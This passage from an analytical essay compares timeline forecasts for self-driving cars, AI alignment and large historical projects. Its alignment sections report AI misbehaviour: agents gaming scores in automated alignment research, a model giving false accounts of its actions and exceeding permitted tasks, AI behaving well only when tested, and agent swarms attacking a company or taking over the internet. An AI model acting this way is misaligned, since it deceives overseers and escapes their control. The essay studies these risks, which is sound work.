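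In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars must drive to show that they match the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They also calculated how long this would take 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. The first three rows of this table give their results, and the last two apply the same formula to stricter standards.

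| Rate the test should rule out exceeding, per 100 million miles | Miles without a failure | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| 190 reported crashes | 1.6 million | 1 month |
| 77 reported injuries | 3.9 million | 2 months |
| 1.09 deaths | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| 0.109 deaths | 2.75 billion | 125 years |
| 0.0109 deaths | 27.5 billion | 1,250 years |

Each tenfold increase in reliability requires ten times as many test miles. These are the most favourable cases, because they assume a perfect record. A single death would raise the requirement in the third row to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a car would have to drive about 11 billion miles to show with reasonable certainty that it causes 20 per cent fewer deaths than human drivers do, which would take their 100 cars 518 years. They concluded that no company could prove its cars safe by test driving before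 releasing them, and suggested simulation and small pilot services as ways to learn more.

### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022, described the same problem in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Around 2014, a friend at Google's project gave him a ride around Palo Alto. The car drove perfectly, and he thought the product was very close. He now says he is "very unimpressed by demos" and attributes the delay to a "march of nines".

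A car that works 90 per cent of the time has one nine of reliability, one that works 99 per cent has two, and one that works 99.9 per cent has three. Karpathy thinks each nine takes the same amount of work. He estimated that his team at Tesla achieved two or three nines in five years, and said there were more to go.

If he is right, people can easily mistake early progress for near-completion. A team whose car handles 99 per cent of trips, but needs to handle 99.9999 per cent, has reached two nines out of six. It has done a third of the work, though it seems to have only 1 per cent left. At Tesla's pace, the other four nines would take about seven to ten years.

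Karpathy's rule is an experienced engineer's impression, and he wasn't sure how many nines his own team had achieved. The rule also covers only the work of improving the car. Even if that work stays constant from one nine to the next, the driving needed to confirm each improvement grows tenfold. A company can keep up only if its fleet grows quickly or it finds a way to test with fewer miles.

Knowing that rare failures matter doesn't seem to be enough to prevent overconfident forecasts. In May 2017 Musk said that a car that worked 99.9 per cent of the time would be useless, because nobody would sleep in a car that crashed on one trip in a thousand. In the same answer he predicted that drivers would be able to sleep at the wheel in about two years. His confidence resembles the planning fallacy that Buehler studied.

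### Driverless taxis in late 2026

Self-driving taxis now exist, although they arrived late and work only in certain places. By September 2026, Waymo had opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, for a total of 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October, it added almost 250 square miles to its service areas in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

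Waymo's paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 a week in March 2026, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*, a Greek news report. The company gave 1.53 million rides in California alone in September 2026, a record for the state. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) adds that the cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger.

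Waymo's business is still small compared with Uber's. Half a million rides a week is about 26 million a year, while Liberal.gr reports roughly 13.5 billion Uber trips in 2025. In 2018 Waymo announced plans for up to 20,000 Jaguar cars, enough for about a million trips a day. In March 2026 it was providing about 71,000 a day.

Tesla's service is smaller and newer than Waymo's. Reuters' *Tesla rolls out unsupervised robotaxis in Austin* (2026) reported in June that driverless Teslas could operate throughout the Austin area, but that Tesla had only about 50 vehicles there, compared with Waymo's more than 250. Engadget's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026) reported that users of a tracking app logged 170 Tesla rides in Austin over two weeks that August, all without a safety monitor. It warned, however, that remote drivers had been connected to some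 earlier rides that appeared to be unsupervised. Musk had said that monitors would be gone from the whole fleet by the end of 2025.

Tesla's fleet is growing quickly. By 17 November it had 1,507 vehicles registered for driverless use in Texas, 186 more than Waymo, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). Some of these cars may not be carrying passengers. UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026) reports that Tesla's taxis cover only parts of each city and mostly keep to slower roads.

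Musk's older promise was that people's own Teslas would drive themselves. Tesla now says this may begin in the second quarter of 2027, but only for cars that their owners add to its taxi network, and only in areas where its taxis already run. Many owners who paid for Full Self-Driving have a computer that can't support unsupervised driving. Measured from December 2015, even this limited version would have an overrun ratio of about 5.7 if it arrived on that schedule.

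People are also still involved when the driver's seat is empty. Karpathy told Patel that the companies have moved the person "to somewhere where you can't see them", in remote operations centres, although he said he didn't know the details of Waymo's system. Waymo says its remote staff respond to queries from its cars but don't steer them. Karpathy doesn't consider self-driving finished, because for him it means that people no longer need a driving licence. By that standard, Urmson's target is still unmet, and every ratio in the table of promises is too low.

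### How safe the driverless cars are

Waymo has much better safety evidence than its competitors. Its researchers count crashes that the company must report to the federal government, including those that were someone else's fault, and use only miles driven with nobody at the wheel. They compare the results with estimates of how often human drivers crash on similar streets in the same areas.

Two of these studies appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Over the first 7.1 million miles, Waymo's cars had 80 per cent fewer crashes with a reported injury than human drivers, and 55 per cent fewer police-reported crashes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) notes that the comparison corrects for vehicle type, road type and unreported crashes. The second study covered 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into eleven types,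 of which collisions between vehicles at intersections fell the most.

Waymo's latest figures cover 270 million miles up to June 2026. The company reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with an injury than human drivers would have had, and 95 per cent fewer with a serious injury or a death. It estimates that its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes, which implies about 185 instead of about 1,026. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

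A bigger worry is that Waymo's own researchers did much of this work and had to estimate the human crash rate. Two other kinds of evidence help. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re studied liability claims over 25.3 million miles and found 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injuries than with human drivers. When they compared Waymo only with recent cars that have modern safety features, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent, so the newness of Waymo's cars explains little of the gap. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) examines only the mix of crash types across all the companies that report to the government, so it doesn't need mileage data. It can't show that driverless cars crash less often, but the mix is consistent with what Waymo found about intersections.

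The results apply only to the places where Waymo drives. Quartz (2026) notes that these are city roads the company has mapped in advance. The results don't show how its cars would do on an icy mountain road. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a careful, sober driver would be harder to beat.

Deaths are the hardest outcome to assess. Waymo has now driven almost exactly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure assumes no deaths. At least two people died in 2025 in crashes in which another vehicle ran into a driverless Waymo. The national rate would produce about three deaths in 270 million miles. With two deaths, the 95 per cent upper limit is about 2.3 per 100 million miles, or twice the national rate. The sharp fall in serious injuries makes it likely that Waymo also reduces deaths, but there have not yet been enough miles to show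 this from deaths alone.

UA.News reports that Tesla's taxis had driven nearly 2 million miles without supervision by the end of September. Even if nobody died in those miles, the upper limit on the death rate would be 150 per 100 million miles, about 140 times the national rate. The taxis may be very safe, but they haven't driven enough miles to tell from deaths alone.

Kalra and Paddock were right that Waymo couldn't prove its cars safe before releasing them. Waymo started with a small service in easy suburbs, watched for problems, and expanded as the evidence improved. This approach was close to the pilot services they recommended, and it worked because the early failures were rarely catastrophic. Waymo's driverless miles grew almost fortyfold between the first journal study and June 2026.

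### The comparison with alignment

People who think alignment will take a long time can point to self-driving cars as a warning. Chatbots already do roughly what their developers intend in most conversations, much as a good test car in 2014 could handle most streets. The remaining failures come from unusual requests, long unsupervised tasks and situations that their training didn't cover. If each extra nine of reliability takes as much work as the last, most of the work is still to come, even though the systems seem nearly finished. A system used a billion times a day would still fail 1,000 times a day at 99.9999 per cent reliability.

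Karpathy makes this argument about software but does not extend it to alignment. He told Patel that a mistake in important code could leak the personal details of hundreds of millions of people, and that general software engineering may be harder than driving because it covers much more.

Patel objected that much of the decade spent on self-driving went into teaching cars to recognise their surroundings and use common sense, and that today's AI models can already do a good deal of both. Karpathy wasn't fully convinced, because he thinks these models still have many gaps, but he agreed that software spreads more easily than anything physical. Software is also cheaper to test, since a company can run millions of trial conversations without building any cars.

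Other differences make alignment harder. A car crash leaves damage, witnesses and sensor recordings, so engineers can count the crashes, find the cause of each and check that the repair works. A misaligned AI might give bad advice that sounds good, and its users might never find out. It might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. In that case the 3/n rule would be useless, because it assumes that the system behaves the same way in testing as in use.

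Cars also usually fail one at a time. An exception was in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars sent so many requests for help to its remote staff that some cars blocked intersections while they waited. Waymo suspended the service and resumed it the next day. Copies of one AI model share the same flaws, so they too could fail together, and if they were powerful enough, people might not get the chance to correct them. Road testing offers little guidance on a failure that can happen only once, but much more on ordinary mistakes that developers can see and fix.

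## OpenAI's four-year alignment plan and other present estimates

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), by its head of alignment, Jan Leike, and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, announced a team to work on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. Their goal was to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", or by July 2027. Nobody had built such AI, whereas carmakers could already test their machines on the road when they set dates for them. OpenAI promised the work 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by the day of the announcement.

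Leike and Sutskever presented the date as a target. They called it incredibly ambitious and said they might fail, though they were optimistic that a focused effort could succeed. They did not give a number of researchers or list tasks with time estimates. They said superintelligence could arrive before 2030, so perhaps they chose four years to finish before it did, much as Yudkowsky once chose 2010 because of nanotechnology.

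### A machine to do the research

Companies at the time aligned chatbots largely by having people rate answers and training the model to give more of the kind the raters liked. Leike and Sutskever expected this to fail for AI much smarter than people, because a rater can't judge a plan she doesn't understand. They proposed to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person. They would then use vast computing power to scale up its work and align more capable systems step by step.

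The team first had to make sure this automated researcher was itself aligned. The team planned to use AI to help people judge difficult work, and to study how a model trained on tasks that people can check behaves on tasks they can't. It would also automate the search for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside the network, and deliberately train some misaligned models to find out whether its tests caught them.

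Lenat's plan for Cyc and Yudkowsky's plan for a seed AI both counted the human labour needed to reach a point where the machine would continue by itself. Such a plan can look feasible even when the whole job is enormous, but it works only if the machine can continue. OpenAI had better grounds for hope than Lenat did, since language models could already write working code in 2023, whereas Cyc never learned to read well enough to teach itself.

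The team's best-known paper, by Collin Burns and colleagues, appeared in December 2023. Nobody could experiment on a superintelligence, so they used a weak model in place of the human supervisor and a strong one in place of the superintelligence. They trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, including its mistakes. GPT-4 did better than the weaker model, and when the training also reinforced GPT-4's own confident answers, it came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. The method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, a task closer to what is required for alignment training.

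Former members of the team co-wrote two more OpenAI papers in June 2024, one on a model that helps people find errors in code and one on finding recognisable concepts inside GPT-4. All three papers addressed parts of the plan, but none came close to producing an automated researcher.

### Ten months and an unpaid budget

Leike and Sutskever resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team about ten months into its four-year plan. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its "core priorities for quite some time", according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. In August, Fortune (2024) listed Burns and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, his co-author on the December paper, among the later departures.

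The team apparently never received the computing power it was promised. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune in May 2024 that it had received nothing close to 20 per cent of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Quartz adds that the company's leaders reportedly turned down the team's requests for processors repeatedly. The sources were anonymous, but their accounts agreed.

One of them also said that nobody had defined how to count the 20 per cent. Nobody told the team whether it meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or very little until the last year. A later figure is also hard to compare with the promise. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent* reports that a New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1 to 2 per cent of computing power. If OpenAI's total had grown fivefold since the announcement,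 the promised fifth of the old total would be 4 per cent of the new one. The team would still have received less than it was promised, but the shortfall would be much smaller than a comparison of 1 per cent with 20 per cent suggests.

### What anyone can grade before July 2027

OpenAI already appears to have broken its budget promise, which affects how to judge the four-year estimate. Leike and Sutskever can reasonably say that nobody tested their plan as they wrote it. OpenAI can't blame a lack of resources, because it promised its own computers, whereas ERDA's fusion planners depended on Congress for funding.

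It is too early to judge the four-year estimate. By early December 2026, 41 of the 48 months had passed, so we know only that the overrun ratio will be at least 0.85.

In July 2027, the result should be easier to judge than most in this field. A footnote to OpenAI's announcement requires the team to also persuade other machine learning and AI safety researchers that it has succeeded. A survey of researchers could largely settle that, though the footnote doesn't specify how many must agree, or whether a solution from another company would count. If another company solved the problem in time, the four-year estimate would be about right even though OpenAI's plan for meeting it had collapsed.

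Researchers were nowhere near such agreement in late 2026, so OpenAI will very likely miss its target. Because OpenAI had called the target very ambitious, a miss would be only weak evidence that the company judged the odds badly.

### Anthropic tries the automated researcher

Work on the plan's central idea continued after the team disbanded. Leike moved in May 2024 to Anthropic, where Kirchner also works. In April 2026 Anthropic announced on its *Alignment Science Blog* that AI agents had outperformed human researchers on the problem Burns had studied, which is how to train a strong model with only a weaker one as supervisor.

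A larger test followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten known faults in small open models. The faults included deception, inventing facts, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and helping with disguised harmful requests.

For each fault, four agents surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each wrote up a proposed training method before seeing any results. A monitoring program checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying the behaviour of a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about half an hour on one processor, and a separate program scored it. The agents could read each other's results and build on them.

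Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed:

gap closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

A model that goes from 60 to 90 out of 100 has gained 30 of the 40 missing points, or closed 75 per cent of the gap. The agents had three to five benchmarks for each fault, and Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when progress is uneven. Closing 80 per cent of the gap on one benchmark and 20 per cent on another gives √(0.8 × 0.2), or 40 per cent, and the score is zero if there is no improvement on one of them. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

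Anthropic reports that the agents made progress on all ten faults, closing between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap. The top method for each fault also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better in almost every case.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

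Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people to propose methods. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year, 2.5 years on average, and had written a paper on at least one of the faults. Each could spend up to eight hours on an idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on each of those seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass the best human idea.

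Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The people submitted an idea and never saw how it scored, while the agents could learn from every attempt. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 tries, so it includes some luck.

Anthropic's summary makes the difference look even larger. It compares the 85 per cent of the gap that the agents closed on deception with 20 per cent for people, but the human figure is an average over six researchers' proposals. According to the same summary, the agents' best method did 20 per cent better than the best human method, which must therefore have closed roughly two-thirds of the gap.

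An agent used about $4 of AI computing an hour, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, compared with $1,200 for one person's eight hours, though the $960 leaves out the cost of the processors used for training.

This is good evidence that AI can take over much of the grind in alignment research, but there is less sign of insight. The agents mostly refined techniques that people had already published, and on sycophancy 98 per cent of their methods were versions of a single approach. Chen and colleagues also ran agents that had to start from a human idea, and these did no better on these tasks than agents that chose their own direction. Even so, people had already chosen the faults, built the benchmarks and written the papers that the agents read.

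In a separate trial, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, worked on an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, Sonnet had closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The trial tested the step OpenAI's plan needed most, in which one AI helps to align a more capable one. But the early version had already received some alignment training. Sonnet was also working to improve scores on the same kind of automated audit that produced the final figures, while Anthropic's normal training has to deal with many faults outside these ten.

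### Faults without a benchmark

Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance, and none became a method the researchers reported. They warn that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. An agent that pursued a high score aggressively enough might tamper with the scoring.

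They also say that their results may not extend to research that is hard to check. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, explain why this limit could matter. Automated research might fail because the agents sabotage it or nobody finds a solution. They argue that it could also fail when the agents are honest and appear to succeed, because much of alignment research consists of vague tasks where neither people nor other agents would notice a systematic mistake. Developers would then be confident in an AI that wasn't aligned.

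A failure of this kind would also make it harder to grade the estimate correctly. Researchers know that a project is late when they haven't found a solution, but if they accept a wrong one, the project appears to have finished on time. OpenAI's footnote allows this error because a community can be convinced by a wrong solution.

Anthropic has already had a milder version of the problem. After incidents involving its models in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic said that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for that behaviour, which help with a fault that has already appeared but may miss a different one.

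In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, over safety concerns from its tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor. In some tests it gave false accounts of what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". The company will keep the underlying model and train it further, according to *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* (Asianet News).

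It is encouraging that the tests found a problem and that the company gave up a launch because of it. But a newer model was less honest than its predecessor, more than three years into a four-year plan to solve a much harder version of the problem. Estimates of the remaining work that assume steady improvement should allow for some setbacks. OpenAI hasn't published enough about the tests to show how large this one was.

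### How much work, and how many years

Others have estimated the difficulty of alignment without giving a date. In March 2023 Anthropic described three scenarios and said it didn't know which was true. In the optimistic one, existing methods are already largely enough. In the intermediate one, safety takes a major scientific and engineering effort but is achievable. In the pessimistic one, people can't control an AI much more capable than themselves, so nobody should build one.

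Chris Olah, one of its founders, turned this into a scale that June. It ran from alignment being trivial to its being impossible, with three levels of difficulty in between: the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP. P versus NP is an open question in computer science about whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solution it can quickly check. Olah preferred to spread his probability widely along the scale.

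His examples show that difficulty alone doesn't determine how many years a problem takes. More than half a century passed between Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 and James Watt's much better one, with few people working on the problem at any time. Apollo was a far larger job, but it took about eight years because hundreds of thousands of people worked on it. P versus NP has been open since 1971, and hiring a hundred thousand mathematicians might not settle it. Calling alignment "as hard as Apollo" is therefore an estimate of the amount of work, with almost no indication of when it would be finished.

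Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI before Leike, used a rough outside view. He told the research group AI Impacts in 2019 that many problems about algorithms can either be solved within a hundred years or be proved impossible. This made him think alignment was reasonably likely to be easy. The hundred years is an upper limit for a class of problems, most of which get far less attention than AI does now, so it is a less pessimistic estimate for alignment than it may sound.

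The most prominent recent estimate came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who argued in September that companies should slow the improvement of their models (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei 2026). He thought developers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gained them an extra year or two before models became critically dangerous, and they spent that time on alignment. He was worried that AI had started to speed up its own development, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

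The year or two Amodei asks for would come on top of whatever time is left, and he promises a large reduction in risk without saying that the problem would be solved, so this isn't an estimate of how long alignment will take. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet. If he had that kind of danger in mind, he was asking for about one and a half to three years in total.

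Amodei also thinks that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people in any serious way. On this view, a year of research on today's models is worth much more than a year of research on the 2023 models, so an estimate in years means little without a start date.

Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He says that people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices, and that he believes it is possible to build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the essay doesn't explain why Amodei believes this.

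Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a much longer estimate the next day. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence, even with AI to help them. His group favours an international deal to slow AI down, and a long estimate supports that case. A company that intends to keep building has a similar interest in a short estimate.

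| Estimate | Calendar time | Amount of work | What a grader would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023 | "in four years" | A fifth of its computing power, with no number of people | Researchers' opinion in July 2027 |
| Anthropic's intermediate scenario, March 2023 | None | A major scientific and engineering effort | A definition of "major" |
| Christiano, 2019 | Usually within a hundred years, unless impossible | None | A solution, or a proof that there is none |
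| Amodei, September 2026 | "an extra year or two" | None | A way to measure how far the risk fell |
| Lifland, December 2026 | "many years of slowdown" | None | Agreement on what "very small" risk means |

None of these estimates gives a number of person-years. OpenAI comes closest to giving a budget, but in computing power. That may be the more useful unit if AI does most of the research, but converting the work into years then requires knowing how much of it AI can speed up. Suppose the remaining work would take today's researchers three years. If AI made all of it ten times faster, it would take less than four months. If half of it consisted of long experiments that AI can't speed up, those would still take 1.5 years and the rest 0.15, or about 20 months in total.

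Chen and colleagues expect something like the second case. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each needed only half an hour of training. Some faults may appear only when an AI works on a task for days, and researchers would need many such runs to test a remedy. Capabilities are usually easier to measure, so they could improve faster than alignment.

A delay also doesn't always gain as much time as its length suggests. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 employees to alignment and security. Lifland's group estimates that a six-week delay of this sort postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

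Amodei also wants a law barring companies from using a much more capable new model to improve its successors for the first 60 to 90 days. Lifland's group expects this to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The model behind this estimate is uncertain, but if the estimate is roughly right, the waiting period would provide about a sixth of the shorter delay that Amodei asked for in September.

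## Projects that finished on time and forecasts that were too slow

Most of the older estimates that can be checked, from Dartmouth to the robot taxi, were too optimistic, but famous failures give a one-sided picture. The Manhattan Project, Apollo and the Human Genome Project were just as ambitious, and each finished close to a date its planners had written down years earlier. Some problems that experts thought would take decades or centuries were solved within a few years.

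### The atomic bomb

In July 1941 a committee of British scientists known as MAUD concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible. The Nuclear Museum's *MAUD Committee Report* (1941) gives the industrial engineers' estimate that material for the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943 if no major unforeseen difficulty arose. They expected the plant to cost about £5 million, or $20 million. The United States had enough material in July 1945, so the work took about 1.6 times as long as estimated. The American plant that used the same method cost about $512 million, roughly 25 times the estimate.

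American estimates also started out too low. In March 1942 Vannevar Bush, who directed the country's wartime research, wrote to President Roosevelt that a bomb would apparently need less material than he had thought (*Bush's Letter to Roosevelt*, 1942). In June he expected a bomb by early 1944. By December the physicists had decided that it needed 15 to 25 kilograms of material, not 5 to 10, which meant larger plants.

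That month Bush's committee made a much more careful forecast, preserved in the National Security Archive's *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942). The committee saw an extremely small chance of starting production before June 1944, a somewhat better chance before January 1945, and a good chance by the end of June 1945. All three dates assumed the highest priority for materials and workers. The first test came on 16 July 1945, so the ratio for time is almost exactly 1. Output was lower than planned. In a covering letter, also in the National Security Archive (1942), Bush expected enough material for six bombs in the first half of 1945, but the project had used enough for only three by early August.

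The cost estimate was much less accurate. The committee put the whole programme at about $400 million, but warned that nobody could estimate the amount "even approximately". Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives the actual cost from 1942 to 1945 as $1.89 billion, 4.7 times the estimate.

The Manhattan Project met its target date partly because it could overspend. Its leaders didn't know which way of making bomb material would work, so they built plants for several. They also skipped the pilot plants that engineers normally build first, which led to shutdowns and "endless troubleshooting", according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Congress could do little about the rising cost because the project was kept secret from nearly all its members, as Wellerstein (2013) explains in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*. ERDA's fusion planners, by contrast, had to ask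 for their money in public every year.

In December 1942 scientists achieved the first chain reaction. They thought uranium-235 was at least 95 per cent likely to explode, but they were less sure about plutonium. In 1944 they found that plutonium wouldn't work in the simple design, in which a gun fires one piece of material into another. They had to work out how to squeeze a ball of plutonium with explosives, a method called implosion. At the end of that year General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, admitted in his *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* that scientific difficulties had ended hopes of an implosion bomb by late spring 1945. He still expected a uranium gun bomb by about 1 August, and it was ready within days of that date.

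Whether the Manhattan Project was on time also depends on its purpose. Its founders wanted a bomb before Germany had one, and thought they might need it against Germany, which surrendered two months before the first test.

### The moon landing

According to Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo*, a NASA group under George Low estimated in February 1961 that astronauts could land on the moon between 1968 and 1970 for about $7 billion, without any major breakthroughs. The landing came in July 1969, in the middle of the range. Dreier's *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap* (2019) puts the cost at $25.8 billion including buildings and salaries, or 3.7 times the estimate.

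James Webb, who took over NASA that month, gave a more accurate cost estimate. By April he was telling Congress to expect $20 billion to $40 billion. *Costs of Apollo and the Shuttle Program* repeats a story from Piers Bizony's book about Webb, in which his staff first projected $10 billion. Webb objected that they were assuming everything would work every time. They raised the figure to $13 billion, and he told Congress it would be upwards of $20 billion, calling the difference "an administrator's discount". Apollo's actual cost was 1.3 times the $20 billion estimate, or 1.0 times if only the $20.6 billion of direct costs counts.

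Webb allowed extra time as well. NASA had originally aimed for 1967, but he asked the White House to promise only a landing by the end of the decade, according to American Spacecraft's *The NASA Position*. He wrote to President Kennedy that the chance of meeting a target date so far ahead, such as late 1967, was "no better than fifty-fifty", but that the odds of landing within the decade were "excellent" (NASA, 1962). He wanted the earlier date because it would keep people working hard. The landing came more than a year and a half after that date, but five months before Kennedy's deadline.

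NASA needed the spare time. In January 1967 a fire during a ground test killed three astronauts, and NASA didn't launch another crew until October 1968. Even Webb had lost some confidence before the fire. In spring 1964, after Congress cut his budget request by more than a tenth, he would say only that a landing within the decade was possible if everything went well, according to Apollo Explorer's *Where No Man Has Gone Before*.

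Apollo's engineers knew the physics, but according to NASA, the United States had only about 15 minutes of human spaceflight experience when Kennedy set the goal. Low's group got the date right, but it had the wrong route in mind. It considered flying directly to the moon's surface or refuelling in Earth orbit, whereas NASA later decided to send a small lander down from a spacecraft orbiting the moon.

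### The human genome

The Human Genome Project began in 1990, and its planners expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion, according to CBS News. In April 2003 its leaders announced that they had finished more than two years early, as reported in *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003) from NHGRI, the American government's genome research institute. The ratio of actual to planned time was therefore about 0.83.

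NHGRI also says the project came in under budget. That is true only after adjusting for inflation, and "roughly on budget" would be a fairer description. The yearly figures in the Department of Energy's *Human Genome Project Budget* add up to about $3.6 billion of American spending from 1991 to 2003. In 1991 dollars that is about $3.0 billion, or $2.7 billion without the final year.

The project also hadn't read the whole genome. NHGRI's *2003* explains that a "finished" sequence could have one error in 10,000 letters and a few short gaps, and that some regions were difficult or impossible to read with the technology of the time. The project reached just over 92 per cent of the genome, according to yourgenome's *When was the Human Genome Project completed?*. Many of the missing parts were long repetitive stretches, which are hard to assemble from short fragments because the fragments look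 alike. Another group published the first essentially complete sequence in 2022, and the Y chromosome followed in 2023. Measured to 2022, the ratio is 2.1. But the 2003 sequence covered about 99 per cent of the regions that contain genes, which is what most researchers needed.

The planners knew in advance that the genome had about 3 billion letters to sequence, and scientists had been able to read DNA reliably since the late 1970s. The planners were badly wrong about some of the biology. The Department of Energy and NIH's *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (1990) put the number of human genes at 100,000, about five times the number of protein-coding genes that people have. This hardly affected the schedule, because the amount of sequencing depended on the number of letters, not genes.

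The Human Genome Project did need sequencing to become much cheaper. At 1990 prices of a dollar or more per letter, the sequence alone would have used up the budget, but by the end the price was less than nine cents a letter. Progress looked poor for years, and in 1998, more than halfway through the schedule, the project had finished only a few per cent of the sequence. That year a private company, Celera, set out to finish first, and the public project brought its deadline forward to 2003.

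| Estimate | Overrun ratio for time | Overrun ratio for cost |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, December 1942 | 1.0 | 4.7 |
| Moon landing, Low's group, February 1961 | 1.0 (middle of range) | 3.7 |
| Moon landing, Kennedy's deadline and Webb's $20 billion, 1961 | 0.95 | 1.0 to 1.3 |
| Human genome, 1990, as declared complete in 2003 | 0.83 | 0.9 to 1.0 |
| Human genome, 1990, measured to 2022 | 2.1 | Not calculated |

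### Experts who expected too little

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Nine years later physicists in Chicago had a working reactor. Rutherford was discussing experiments that fired particles at atoms and mostly missed, a hopeless way to produce energy, and nobody discovered fission until December 1938. He gave no date, so his remark has no overrun ratio, but a government that relied on it would have been unprepared.

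Wilbur Wright later recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901, after a disappointing season of glider tests, that people wouldn't fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in December 1903, so the ratio of actual to forecast time was about 0.05. Wilbur knew the subject well. The brothers had built their gliders using published lift figures that didn't match their results, and in the autumn of 1901 they built a wind tunnel to measure lift themselves.

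Computer Go was another surprise. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut thought a computer might need a hundred years or more to beat the best people at this board game. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, guessed ten years. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016, so the ratios are about 0.2 for both men. (Simon's forecast for chess had been wrong by a factor of four in the opposite direction.)

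Biologists spent about fifty years trying to predict the shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. Janet Thornton, a leading researcher in the field, had begun to think nobody would solve the problem in her lifetime. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of most proteins in a blind test about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them. It learned from roughly 170,000 structures that scientists had worked out by experiment over decades, so the slow part of the work was largely done and a new method could make quick use of it. AlphaFold didn't explain how a protein folds, so whether it solved the whole problem depends on how the problem is defined.

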